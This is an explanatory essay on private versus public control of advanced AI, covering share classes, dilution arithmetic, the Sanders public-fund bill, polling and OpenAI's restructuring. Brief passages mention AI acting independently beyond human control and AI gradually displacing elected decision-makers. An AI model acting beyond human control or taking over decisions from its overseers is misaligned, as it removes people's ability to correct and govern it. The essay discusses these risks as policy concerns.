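# Private versus public control of advanced AI, and how windfall funds could buy shares in AI companies

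## What private and public control of AI mean

A small number of private companies develop the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Under private control, their owners and managers decide, within the law, what to build, when to release it and what to do with the money it earns. Public control means that a government or another body acting for the public makes these decisions or takes part in them. The two are often combined. For example, a state may regulate AI companies, own some of their shares or run its own laboratory.

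Who makes decisions about AI is a separate question from who receives the money it earns, though debates often confuse the two. The Windfall Clause, for example, is a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits. A company could keep that promise in full and still make every decision itself.

### The technology and its developers

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The comparison comes from a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and grant-maker. Other writers use the word for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes three levels instead. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons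 changed warfare. It is "transformative" if its effects are comparable to those of electricity, and "radically transformative" if they match those of the Industrial Revolution. The paper also argues that AI could reach the top level without a human-like mind, for instance as many separate services that together do most of the work people are now paid to do.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, whatever effects it has. There is no agreed test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of mental tests that psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human thinking is not general. According to *Definitional alignment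 before capability alignment* (2026), systems tested in 2025 failed the well-educated-adult standard, which requires matching the adult in every area, because they scored high on knowledge but had serious gaps in long-term memory. A contract that took effect "when AGI arrives" would invite a dispute over whether it had arrived, which is harder to measure than profits.

The main American developers have different legal forms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It first sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Google DeepMind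 belongs to Google's listed parent, Alphabet, which presents the laboratory's Nobel-winning work as its own in its *2024 annual report*. xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and a Texas corporation, which bought it before filing for its own share offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a listed company that builds its own models and is run by its founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

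OpenAI's for-profit arm is also a public benefit corporation. Despite the name, such a company has private owners, and its legal form gives no public authority a vote or a board seat.

### Profit rights and control rights

A share carries profit rights and control rights, which companies can separate. Profit rights are the claim on dividends and on the proceeds of selling the share. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, through votes, board seats or vetoes.

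Imagine an AI company called Larch with 1 billion shares. Its founders hold 200 million, each with one vote. Outside investors hold the other 800 million as non-voting shares, which carry the same right to profits. If Larch pays out $10 billion, or $10 a share, the investors receive $8 billion and the founders $2 billion, but the founders still cast every vote at the annual meeting.

Suppose a public fund buys 50 million of the non-voting shares. It collects $500 million, or 5% of the payout. If Larch then plans to release a model that the fund's beneficiaries think is dangerous, the fund can only protest or sell its shares. If the fund had instead bought 101 million of the founders' shares, it would have a claim to 10.1% of the profits and hold 50.5% of the votes, enough to choose the board in an ordinary election.

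A shareholder's vote is useful mainly for electing the board. Shareholders seldom decide on products or safety tests; the directors appoint managers, who make those decisions. A right to name directors can therefore matter more than a large stake. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the for-profit company and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation alone appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) still described the foundation as in control.

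Other developers separate the two kinds of right by issuing several classes of share. The table draws on Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It leaves out a class of Anthropic shares for employees that carries no profit rights and gives holders a vote on only a few matters.

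| Share class | Profit rights | Control rights |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Class A | Yes | One vote per share |
| Alphabet Class B | Yes | Ten votes per share |
| Alphabet Class C | Yes | None |
| Anthropic Class A | Yes | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of votes in all |
| Anthropic Class N | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| Anthropic Class F (one share, the founders') | None | 50.1% of votes on most matters |
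| Anthropic Class T (a trust's) | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| SpaceX Class A | Yes | One vote per share |
| SpaceX Class B | Yes | Ten votes per share, and elects a majority of the board |

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5,868 million Class A shares, 835 million Class B and 5,527 million Class C in July 2026. Class B makes up about 7% of the shares but about 59% of the votes, while Class C makes up 45% of the shares and has no votes. Anthropic warns investors that the votes of people who bought shares in its offering will generally not affect the outcome of anything.

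Large investors have fought such arrangements for years. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of fund overseers objected that Musk would have 79% of the control of SpaceX with 42% of the equity, against the principle of "one share, one vote". They argued that shareholders would carry most of the risk and could not remove Musk from the top posts without his own votes. Yet these arrangements are becoming more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years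 on the market. This is weak evidence that concentrated control makes companies better, because the founders investors most want to back are also the ones who can insist on keeping the votes.

### How new shares dilute old ones

A public fund can take over existing shares in a company, which doesn't change the other owners' percentages. The company can also create new shares for the fund. Everyone else then owns a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution.

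The number of new shares follows from a little algebra. Let n be the number of existing shares, m the number of new ones and s the stake that the fund should end up with, as a fraction. After the issue there are n + m shares, of which the fund holds m, so s = m / (n + m). Solving for m gives

m = s × n / (1 − s)

For a 5% stake in Larch, which has 1,000 million shares, m = 0.05 × 1,000 / 0.95, or about 52.6 million. Issuing 50 million, which is 5% of the existing shares, would give a stake of only 4.8%, because the new shares raise the total to 1,050 million. The difference between m and the same percentage of existing shares grows with the stake. A 20% stake takes 250 million new shares, a 50% stake takes 1,000 million, and a 90% stake takes 9,000 million, but no number of new shares can produce a 100% stake.

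Each existing owner's percentage is multiplied by 1 − s, so someone with 10% of Larch has 9.5% after the fund arrives. Whether that person is poorer depends on what the fund pays for its shares. Suppose Larch is worth $100 billion, or $100 a share. If the fund pays $100 for each new share, Larch gains about $5.3 billion in cash, and the old owners hold 95% of a company worth $105.3 billion, so their shares are still worth $100 billion. If the fund pays nothing, they hold 95% of $100 billion, and $5 billion has passed from them to the fund.

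Issuing new shares can dilute votes and profits by different amounts. If Larch's 52.6 million new shares are non-voting, the founders' claim on profits falls from 20% to 19%, but they keep every vote. If the new shares carry votes, the same 5% stake gives the fund about 21% of the votes, because only 200 million voting shares existed before. A company can also protect its founders' votes from dilution. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's single Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes however much new stock the company issues.

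In its initial offering of 980 million Class A shares, Anthropic sold 956,351,354 new shares, and existing holders sold the other 23,648,646 (Anthropic, 2026). Only the new shares diluted existing shareholders' stakes. The banks that managed the sale then exercised an option to buy another 147 million new shares, which brought the total to 1,127 million at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

Dilution can also depend on a future event. Besides its shares, OpenAI's foundation holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive shares later. If the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the foundation gets additional shares, and it gets more of them the higher the price is above that threshold. As OpenAI points out, the warrant does not dilute other shareholders until then.

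### Forms of public control, from weak to strong

Disclosure rules are the mildest form of public control. A law might require Larch to publish its safety tests and report accidents. Officials and voters would learn what the company is doing, but Larch would still make its own decisions, though perhaps more carefully because people were watching.

Under licensing, Larch needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases certain models, and the regulator can refuse or attach conditions. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) collects proposals that include a new AI authority modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines may be sold. A licensing body's power is mostly limited to a veto, so it can stop Larch from releasing a model but cannot make Larch work on malaria.

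A public minority shareholding makes the state, or a fund acting for the public, a part-owner of the company. With ordinary voting shares, it can speak at meetings, put forward proposals and perhaps help elect a director, but the other owners can outvote it if they vote together. A majority shareholding, measured by votes, lets it choose the board and, through the board, the managers. Larch would still be a company with its own staff, contracts and, usually, other shareholders.

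State-run development gives the government the most control. The government pays for the work, employs or directs the people who do it, and decides what happens to the results. It may build a new laboratory or nationalise an existing one, which means transferring a private company to state ownership and direction.

The order is rough, and shareholding is hard to place in it because the control it gives depends on the terms of the shares. A public fund with 5% of Larch in non-voting shares strictly speaking has no control, and it has less influence over a dangerous release than a licensing office that owns nothing. But a very small holding with the right terms could give a government more control than a licence would. Anthropic's Class T stock is a single share with no claim on profits, and the trust that holds it elects most of the board. A government could in principle hold a share like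 that. A state can also license a company and own part of it at the same time.

### Who the public is

The word "public" is confusing because, in finance, a company "goes public" when it sells shares on a stock exchange to anyone with the money to buy them. A listed company is still under private control in the sense used here.

In arguments about public control, "public" can mean a government, the citizens of one country or all humanity, and an arrangement that serves one of these may not serve the others. If a finance ministry holds shares in an AI company, the government of the day gets an income and possibly a vote, and it may spend the income on things most citizens dislike. A fund that pays each citizen a dividend bypasses the ministry but gives nothing to people in other countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a fund for all of them would leave out nearly everyone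 whom AI may affect. The companies themselves refer to the widest group. OpenAI says that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", and Anthropic names the long-term benefit of humanity as its purpose.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) treat this as a reason to look beyond taxes. They accept that taxation might be preferable overall, and spending tax money has democratic legitimacy because elected governments decide how to do it. But governments spend most of it at home, whereas a company's promise could send money to other countries. The drawback is that no electorate covers the whole world, so nobody can vote out the people who distribute a global fund.

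The phrase "democratising AI", which companies use freely, is similarly ambiguous. Seger and colleagues found four meanings. Some people mean wider use, such as Microsoft's promise to put AI into every application. Others mean wider participation in development, as when more than a thousand volunteers around the world built the language model BLOOM with French government funding. A third group means spreading the profits through philanthropy, taxes or a Windfall Clause. The fourth meaning is democratic governance, in which the people AI affects influence how companies build, use and share it.

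These aims can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs can also find new poisons, so the public might prefer that only licensed researchers use it. Giving the public more say would then restrict who can use the tool, though everyone could still have the medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, because spreading use, development or profits is good only if the people affected would want it. They give the example of Stability AI, whose chief executive defended the free release of its image generator as a way to prevent one unelected body from controlling a powerful technology. The release did spread the technology, but the company made that decision itself.

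The argument for putting governance first is persuasive, but it depends on having a fair way to find out what the affected people want, and Seger and colleagues acknowledge that the available methods are imperfect. National laws and regulators have democratic backing only in democratic countries. Open consultations reach only the people who choose to take part. They consider the most promising method to be an assembly chosen by lot, from one region or the whole world, whose members hear from experts before making recommendations. Meta has already run such assemblies on a nearly global scale. However, a company can ignore an assembly's recommendations unless it has bound itself in advance to follow them.

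## The arguments for and against public control

Supporters of public control give four main reasons. AI companies impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Competition pushes the companies to neglect harm to others. The companies built AI from a common inheritance of writing and research. And control of AGI could give a few people lasting power over everyone else. Opponents answer that a state with AGI may be more dangerous than a company with it, that governments are slow and open to capture by the industries they oversee, that innovation comes from private competition, and that control by one country's public would still leave out the rest of humanity.

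Some of these arguments support public rules, others support public ownership with voting rights, and others support only a public share of the profits. Much of the recent debate is about a bill that US senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, which would make the largest AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. Sanders defends the bill with nearly all of these arguments, so it helps to consider them separately.

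### A say for those who bear the risk

People who face a serious risk should have a say in whether others may impose it. Advanced AI could seriously harm people who have no part in building it, so the public should have a say in how companies build it. Airline passengers accept the risk of flying when they buy a ticket, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot cannot opt out of an epidemic that AI helped somebody to cause. Sanders makes a similar argument in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He fears that AI smarter than humans could come to act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences", and objects that a handful of billionaires are settling the matter with almost no democratic input.

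Lazar and Pascal (2024) note in *AGI and Democracy* that the world's most powerful technology companies had openly declared AGI as their goal. This leads them to ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all.

Some political philosophers think private control would be wrong even if it did no harm. In the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI companies, which can influence what people do and think without having to consider their interests or answer to them. On this view, people need some "counter-control" over a company even if it behaves well.

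A related complaint is that AI companies lack legitimacy, the right to make rules that bind others. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that citizens increasingly read, deliberate and decide through AI, while a few private firms write its rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that such firms exercise public authority that the public never gave them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) adds that openness is no substitute for authorisation. In 2023, Anthropic invited a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model. The paper says this effort, however serious, did not confer democratic authority.

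One objection is that the first premise covers too much, since nearly everything people do puts strangers at some risk, and nobody thinks a town should vote on each car journey. But towns do have speed limits, and they have stricter rules for chemical plants. People have a stronger claim to a say when a risk is bigger and harder to avoid. The argument doesn't show that the public must own whatever creates the risk. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* itself calls for binding public law, rules that companies and public bodies write together, and ways for affected people to challenge them.

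*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that elected governments could provide this say. It argues that democracies already fail to restrain private economic power as part of how they normally work, and that expecting them to restrain the makers of AI is "simply delusional". That seems too strong, since democracies have broken up monopolies and banned profitable products. But it is a fair warning against assuming that governments will use their legal powers against a rich industry.

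### Why competing companies underprice harm

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that pays only part of the cost of an accident will spend too little on preventing it, and competition makes caution more expensive. So if companies alone decide how much risk to take, they will take more than is good for society.

Larch, the imaginary AI company worth $100 billion, can release a model now or test it for three more months. Waiting would cost it $2 billion in profit, which would go to rivals. The tests would cut the chance of a major accident from 2% to 1%. Such an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, so on average the tests would save the world $10 billion. But Larch's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so for them the tests save at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. They do better by skipping the tests, even if the courts would make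 Larch pay everything it has.

Competition is a second problem, because if Larch waits and its rivals don't, an equally dangerous model may come out anyway. If every company has to wait, none loses customers to the others, which may be why some executives want governments to step in. Even leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

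Defenders of private control can point out that accidents also damage a company's reputation, and that insurers and customers will punish a careless company. This pressure works best for small, frequent harms that people can trace to their source, and works badly for a rare disaster that causes more damage than the company is worth.

A public stake in the profits would not remove the company's incentive to skip safety tests, and could make things slightly worse. Skipping the tests leaves Larch's owners $1 billion better off on average, so a public fund with 5% of the shares gains $50 million from a decision that endangers its beneficiaries. Critics of Sanders's bill similarly argue that a government that owns half of a company may hesitate to regulate it. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, replies that critics accuse state owners of chasing profit or of ignoring it, depending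 on which suits their argument. It argues that state owners' behavior depends on the goals of the officials in charge, and gives the examples of Norway's energy company Equinor, which makes large profits, and Sweden's Samhall, which the state runs for social purposes. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks state owners always behave in one way. But it also means that public ownership helps only if officials already want to put safety before revenue, whereas a testing rule or a liability law changes the company's incentives whoever owns it.

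### AI as a common inheritance

Sanders's most distinctive argument is about where AI comes from. In outline:

1. AI companies trained their models on books, art, code and conversations that people produced over generations, mostly without permission or payment.
2. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth.
3. So the public should share in the wealth that AI generates.

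He supports the first premise by quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that AI models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge". The premise is stronger if it includes research, since machine learning began largely in publicly funded universities. He supports the second premise by citing Norway and Alaska, which both put oil revenue into public funds.

*Bernie's Plan to Federalize AI*, in the conservative Patriot Post, objects that the wealth from oil comes from companies that invest capital to meet demand. This is also true of AI, and it shows that investors deserve a return, but not that they deserve all of the wealth. Norway has built up an oil fund of more than $2 trillion, and companies have kept drilling there.

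A bigger difficulty with comparing knowledge to oil is that oil is used up when it is burned, while a book is still there after a model has learned from it. Human writers also learn from other people's books without owing the public half their income. Sanders could answer that a model might put thousands of novelists out of work, which a novelist who reads widely doesn't do. But then the complaint is partly about lost livelihoods, and compensation should go first to the people who lose them.

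The argument also doesn't show why the public's share should be 50%. One standard rule for dividing a joint product is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each contributor's share is the average value they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. If the product is worthless unless it has both humanity's writing and a company's investment, each gets half. If publicly funded research counts as a third indispensable contributor, the public gets two-thirds, for the writing and the research. If chipmakers count as a fourth, the public's share falls back to half. The public's share therefore depends on how the contributors are divided up, and no formula can settle that.

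Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies only a share of the wealth. Authors whose work becomes a film may be owed royalties, but royalties don't let them choose the director. Sanders needs one of the other arguments to justify votes on the board.

### Lasting power in a few hands

AGI could do work that gives organisations power, such as persuading voters, gathering intelligence, breaking into computers and planning wars. A company that was well ahead, or kept its best systems for itself, might therefore outmatch its rivals and even governments. That power could be very hard to take back, so no small private group should have sole control of AGI.

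*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines the AI systems companies use internally, explains how this might happen without a plot. A government comes to depend on a company's AI for important operations, and the company gradually moves from giving advice to making decisions in place of elected institutions. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought also stresses gradual change, which she thinks gets too little attention compared with military coups. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

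How likely this is depends on how far ahead the leading company is. If several companies have systems of similar strength, each limits the others, and a government can change supplier. If one company is far ahead, a government may have to act before it loses the means to do so. The argument is much more useful for identifying the danger of a single controller than for choosing a safe owner. A government that merged the leading laboratories to keep any one company from dominating would create that same danger.

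Ben Goertzel, who runs SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services, argued in reply to Sanders that control by a single entity is dangerous, whether it is a corporation or a government. He thinks AGI should therefore be open-source and collaborative (Miller, 2026, *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies*). Goertzel has held this view for over a decade, though his business depends on it. His alternative avoids a single controller but makes dangerous abilities harder to contain, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

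### The danger of a state with AGI

A company that wants to oppress people needs the state to let it, while a state already has an army, police and prisons. Governments have often been limited by their need for soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse to obey. If AI can do those jobs, no person has to carry out a government's orders. Public control may therefore give AGI to the institution that can do the most harm with it.

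Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, note that the same advances in computing that help citizens inform themselves also provide some of the most sophisticated tools of coercion ever devised. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes Sanders's bill, expects that officials with stakes in AI companies would push them to change their models' output. It quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who warns of a "Central Government AI" with power over information and behaviour. Ma (2026) reports that Sacks opposed the bill even though Trump had hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes, and that Sacks admitted its appeal to conservatives.

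People on the left also worry about public control. People's Policy Project quotes the economist Dean Baker, who asks why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over companies. Sanders himself told reporters he had no great confidence in Trump to do the right thing with a public stake, according to Common Dreams (2026).

People's Policy Project answers that governments can bully companies they don't own. Baker's example was pressure on the broadcaster CBS, in which the government has no shares. It says Trump had also shut down Anthropic's Fable model "with the flick of a pen" without owning any of Anthropic. He had done little with enterprises the state does own, such as the Postal Service and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company. The most he had done with the government's newer stakes was to keep a U.S. Steel plant in Illinois open, using a "golden share" that carries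 special veto rights.

The R Street Institute cites the same steel plant as a warning. It argues that if politicians can stop a company from closing an unprofitable plant, they can also tell an AI company what its models may say. Its argument is stronger on this point. Mail, electricity and steel are poor tests because, unlike AI models, they aren't sources of political news. People's Policy Project also praises state ownership for giving officials finer and faster control than regulation does, but if that is true, a bad government would gain the same control.

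But its example of CBS still weakens the case for relying on rules alone. Regulators can also abuse their discretion. The R Street Institute describes the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Any power that one official can use against a chosen target is dangerous, whether or not the state owns shares. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes limits on that power: emergency AI systems that shut off automatically on a set date, independent boards that can withdraw permission, and mandatory public reports on how the state uses AI.

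### Officials or executives

Another objection is that even well-meaning governments would manage AI badly. Officials know less about AI than the companies do, they move slowly, and the industry has more reason than anyone to lobby them. Public control could therefore lead to bad decisions or decisions that suit the largest companies.

The R Street Institute cites the regulation of American airlines as evidence. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later put him in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it, and he helped Congress do so. The institute also cites reports by the OECD, a group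 of mostly rich countries, on political interference and patronage in state-owned companies.

The airline case is good evidence about regulators that decide which companies may enter a market and what they may charge, but weaker evidence about a rule that every developer must pass the same safety test. It also suggests that a government with half the shares would protect existing companies even more than Kahn's board did. The objection that public control is slow counts more against rules than against ownership because, as People's Policy Project points out, a new statute or regulation can take years, while an owner can act as events unfold.

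In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies with shareholders in many countries develop AGI under government rules. In an online exchange about the paper, a critic objected that the profit motive can corrupt people in a company, as it did in the tobacco industry, and that those who run AI companies may seek kinds of influence that don't show up in profits, for instance by giving a chatbot a political slant. Bostrom replied that government officials, university heads and charity managers misuse their positions too. The objection therefore counts against private control only if the problem is worse in companies. The critic suggested comparing measures of corruption in the two sectors. Bostrom doubted that research could settle the question and thought the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular people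 likely to lead AI companies or a government AGI programme.

That is honest, but it's a shaky basis for institutions that may have to last for decades, because voters can replace a good government with a bad one, and a founder with permanent control can change their mind. Bostrom's other suggestion doesn't require choosing which group to trust. If a company develops AGI under government oversight, a project goes ahead only if both agree to it, whereas a project in a government laboratory needs only the government's agreement.

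Suppose, as an illustration, that a company and a government would each approve a harmful project 30% of the time. If they judge independently and both must approve, the project goes ahead only 9% of the time. But they also block more good projects. If each would approve a good project 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time. The protection disappears when they want the same thing, such as a military advantage that profits the company. It also disappears if the government takes a majority of the company's votes, because the government can then approve a project both for itself and for the company.

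### Competition and innovation

The R Street Institute's first argument against the Sanders bill is that public control would slow AI down and lose some of its benefits. Nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work. Competing companies try many of them, and the failures lose out in the market. Officials have to pick a few and then tend to protect what they picked. The institute points out that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. It adds that if the United States slowed down, it would lose ground to other countries. The Patriot Post makes the same point about China.

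The institute applies the argument to everything from full nationalisation to profit-sharing, but it fits some of these better than others. A fund with non-voting shares doesn't have to pick any technology. Norway owns about 54% of the telecommunications company Telenor and 34% of the bank DNB, according to People's Policy Project, and both are still businesses. Taking shares without payment could deter investment, though, if investors expect it to happen again. An investor who puts $1 billion into a new company and expects $3 billion back would still make money after losing half, but one who expects $1.8 billion would get back $900 million and so would not invest.

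People also disagree about whether AI should be developed quickly. Those who mainly fear harm see slower development as one purpose of public control, and Sanders says that the public must have the ability to slow AI down. Most Americans seem willing to accept some delay. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. A stronger objection to rules is that a country that slows down alone could lose the lead to China, whose government has fewer checks on its power, though this is an equally good reason for agreements between countries.

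### One country's public

Sanders writes that because AI rests on the knowledge of humanity, its wealth "must benefit humanity", but his fund would pay only Americans. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an initial 5% dividend could give everyone in America more than $1,000. If the same $350 billion (5% of $7 trillion) went to everyone alive, each person would get a little over $40. Under Sanders' argument, a Kenyan novelist whose books helped to train a model has the same claim as a novelist in Vermont, but the Kenyan would get nothing from the fund.

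The argument from risk has the same gap, since an accident in California could kill people in Kenya. The usual reply is that no world government exists to own or regulate AI, so the countries where the companies are based have to do it. This reply defends safety rules better than it defends dividends. A rule that prevents an epidemic protects Kenyans even if nobody had them in mind, whereas a dollar paid to an American can't also be paid to a Kenyan. The reply also fails when the danger is the government itself, which may want to use AI against other countries.

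*Digital Domination* argues that domestic institutions will be largely powerless against the worst abuses without institutions above the national level. In a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered American voters, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Bostrom's worldwide shareholding would include foreigners, but only those with money to invest.

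### Which remedy each argument supports

The table presents the strongest version of each argument. A "No" means that the argument gives no reason for the remedy, even if another argument does.

| Argument for public control | Public rules | Public ownership with votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at risk should have a say | Yes | Only if rules fail | No |
| Companies underprice harm | Yes, including liability | Only if officials put safety first | No |
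| AI is a common inheritance | No | No | Yes |
| AGI could give a few people lasting power | Yes | Only with strong checks on the state | No |

The objections apply most strongly to public ownership. Fear of state abuse and of capture is a good reason to keep officials from running AI companies, but little reason to reject a non-voting stake or a general safety standard. The innovation argument is strongest against central direction, and the objection about one country's public is strongest against a national dividend.

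Sanders's position has changed in a way that fits this. In September 2026, three months after introducing his bill, he called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By superintelligence he meant an artificial mind that is smarter than any human and could operate beyond human control. Holding half the votes in the largest American companies would not prevent superintelligence, because another company could build it. A ban would also bind companies that the public doesn't own, and Sanders wanted the government to work with other countries to extend it worldwide.

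### What the public wants

Most Americans want the government to have authority over AI companies, but most don't trust it to use that authority well. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 49% said the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, "even if AI companies disagree". Another 15% preferred the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and 35% were unsure. Support was higher, at 81%, for giving the federal government the power to block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". That wording raises support because it assumes that somebody has already established the risk.

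Questions about trust produce much lower numbers. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in late 2025. Asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 15% named AI companies, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies and 43% independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company, but the result is unfavorable to AI companies.

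These findings are compatible, because people can doubt the government as a regulator and still not want AI companies to regulate themselves. In a CBS News poll (2026), 78% of adults thought that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of 1,002 registered voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% Big Tech. But voters don't seem eager for the state to use AI itself. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports more disapproval than approval for every government use in the survey, including law enforcement and immigration.

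Poll answers about who should control AI depend heavily on the options offered. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, the industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), but the three government options together had 61%. Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to write the rules and that a similar share wanted companies to draw up shared rules, so some people must have wanted both.

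Support for public ownership depends even more on the wording. Verasight described a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public". Of the 849 people told only that "a Senator" had proposed it, 69% were in favour, against 64% of the 841 who heard Sanders's name, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But when Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 voters whether it was appropriate for "the federal government" to acquire a large part of a private company, only 23% said yes. In the same survey, 43% favoured the government's actual stake in the chipmaker Intel and 38% opposed it, but voters preferred by 43% to 32% that the government sell its shares as quickly as possible. Ownership by "the American public" is evidently more popular than ownership by "the federal government", although in practice the government would probably have to set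 up the fund and choose who runs it.

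## How the leading AI companies are governed and how they behave

Only 15% of the people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies with decisions about AI, but the companies make most of those decisions. The chief executive usually makes the final decision on what to build and when to release it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a separate body that doesn't answer to investors can replace directors. Google, Meta and SpaceX have no similar arrangement. Several events in 2026 tested how well these arrangements work.

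### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger models. Under its capped-profit model, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. In a simplified version, investors put in $10 billion, all capped at 100 times their investment, and the company pays them first, up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually pays out V trillion dollars, the nonprofit gets V − 1 trillion, or nothing if V is below 1. An ordinary 26% shareholding would bring it 0.26 × V trillion. The two are equal when V = 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, so the nonprofit does better under the cap only if total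 payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

| Total payout | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap and made roughly the exchange that the table describes. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company in ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with everyone else's. The foundation is better off than before if OpenAI merely does very well, but worse off if OpenAI makes windfall profits. The warrant for extra shares would make up some of that loss.

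Critics thought the nonprofit had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because it was giving up a claim on the trillions that OpenAI would earn if AGI went well. OpenAI pointed to the warrant in reply. In the simplified example, if the only possible payouts are $1 trillion and $5 trillion, the cap is worth more on average whenever the chance of the larger payout is above about 9%. So people who take OpenAI's own AGI forecasts seriously have the most reason to think the price was low.

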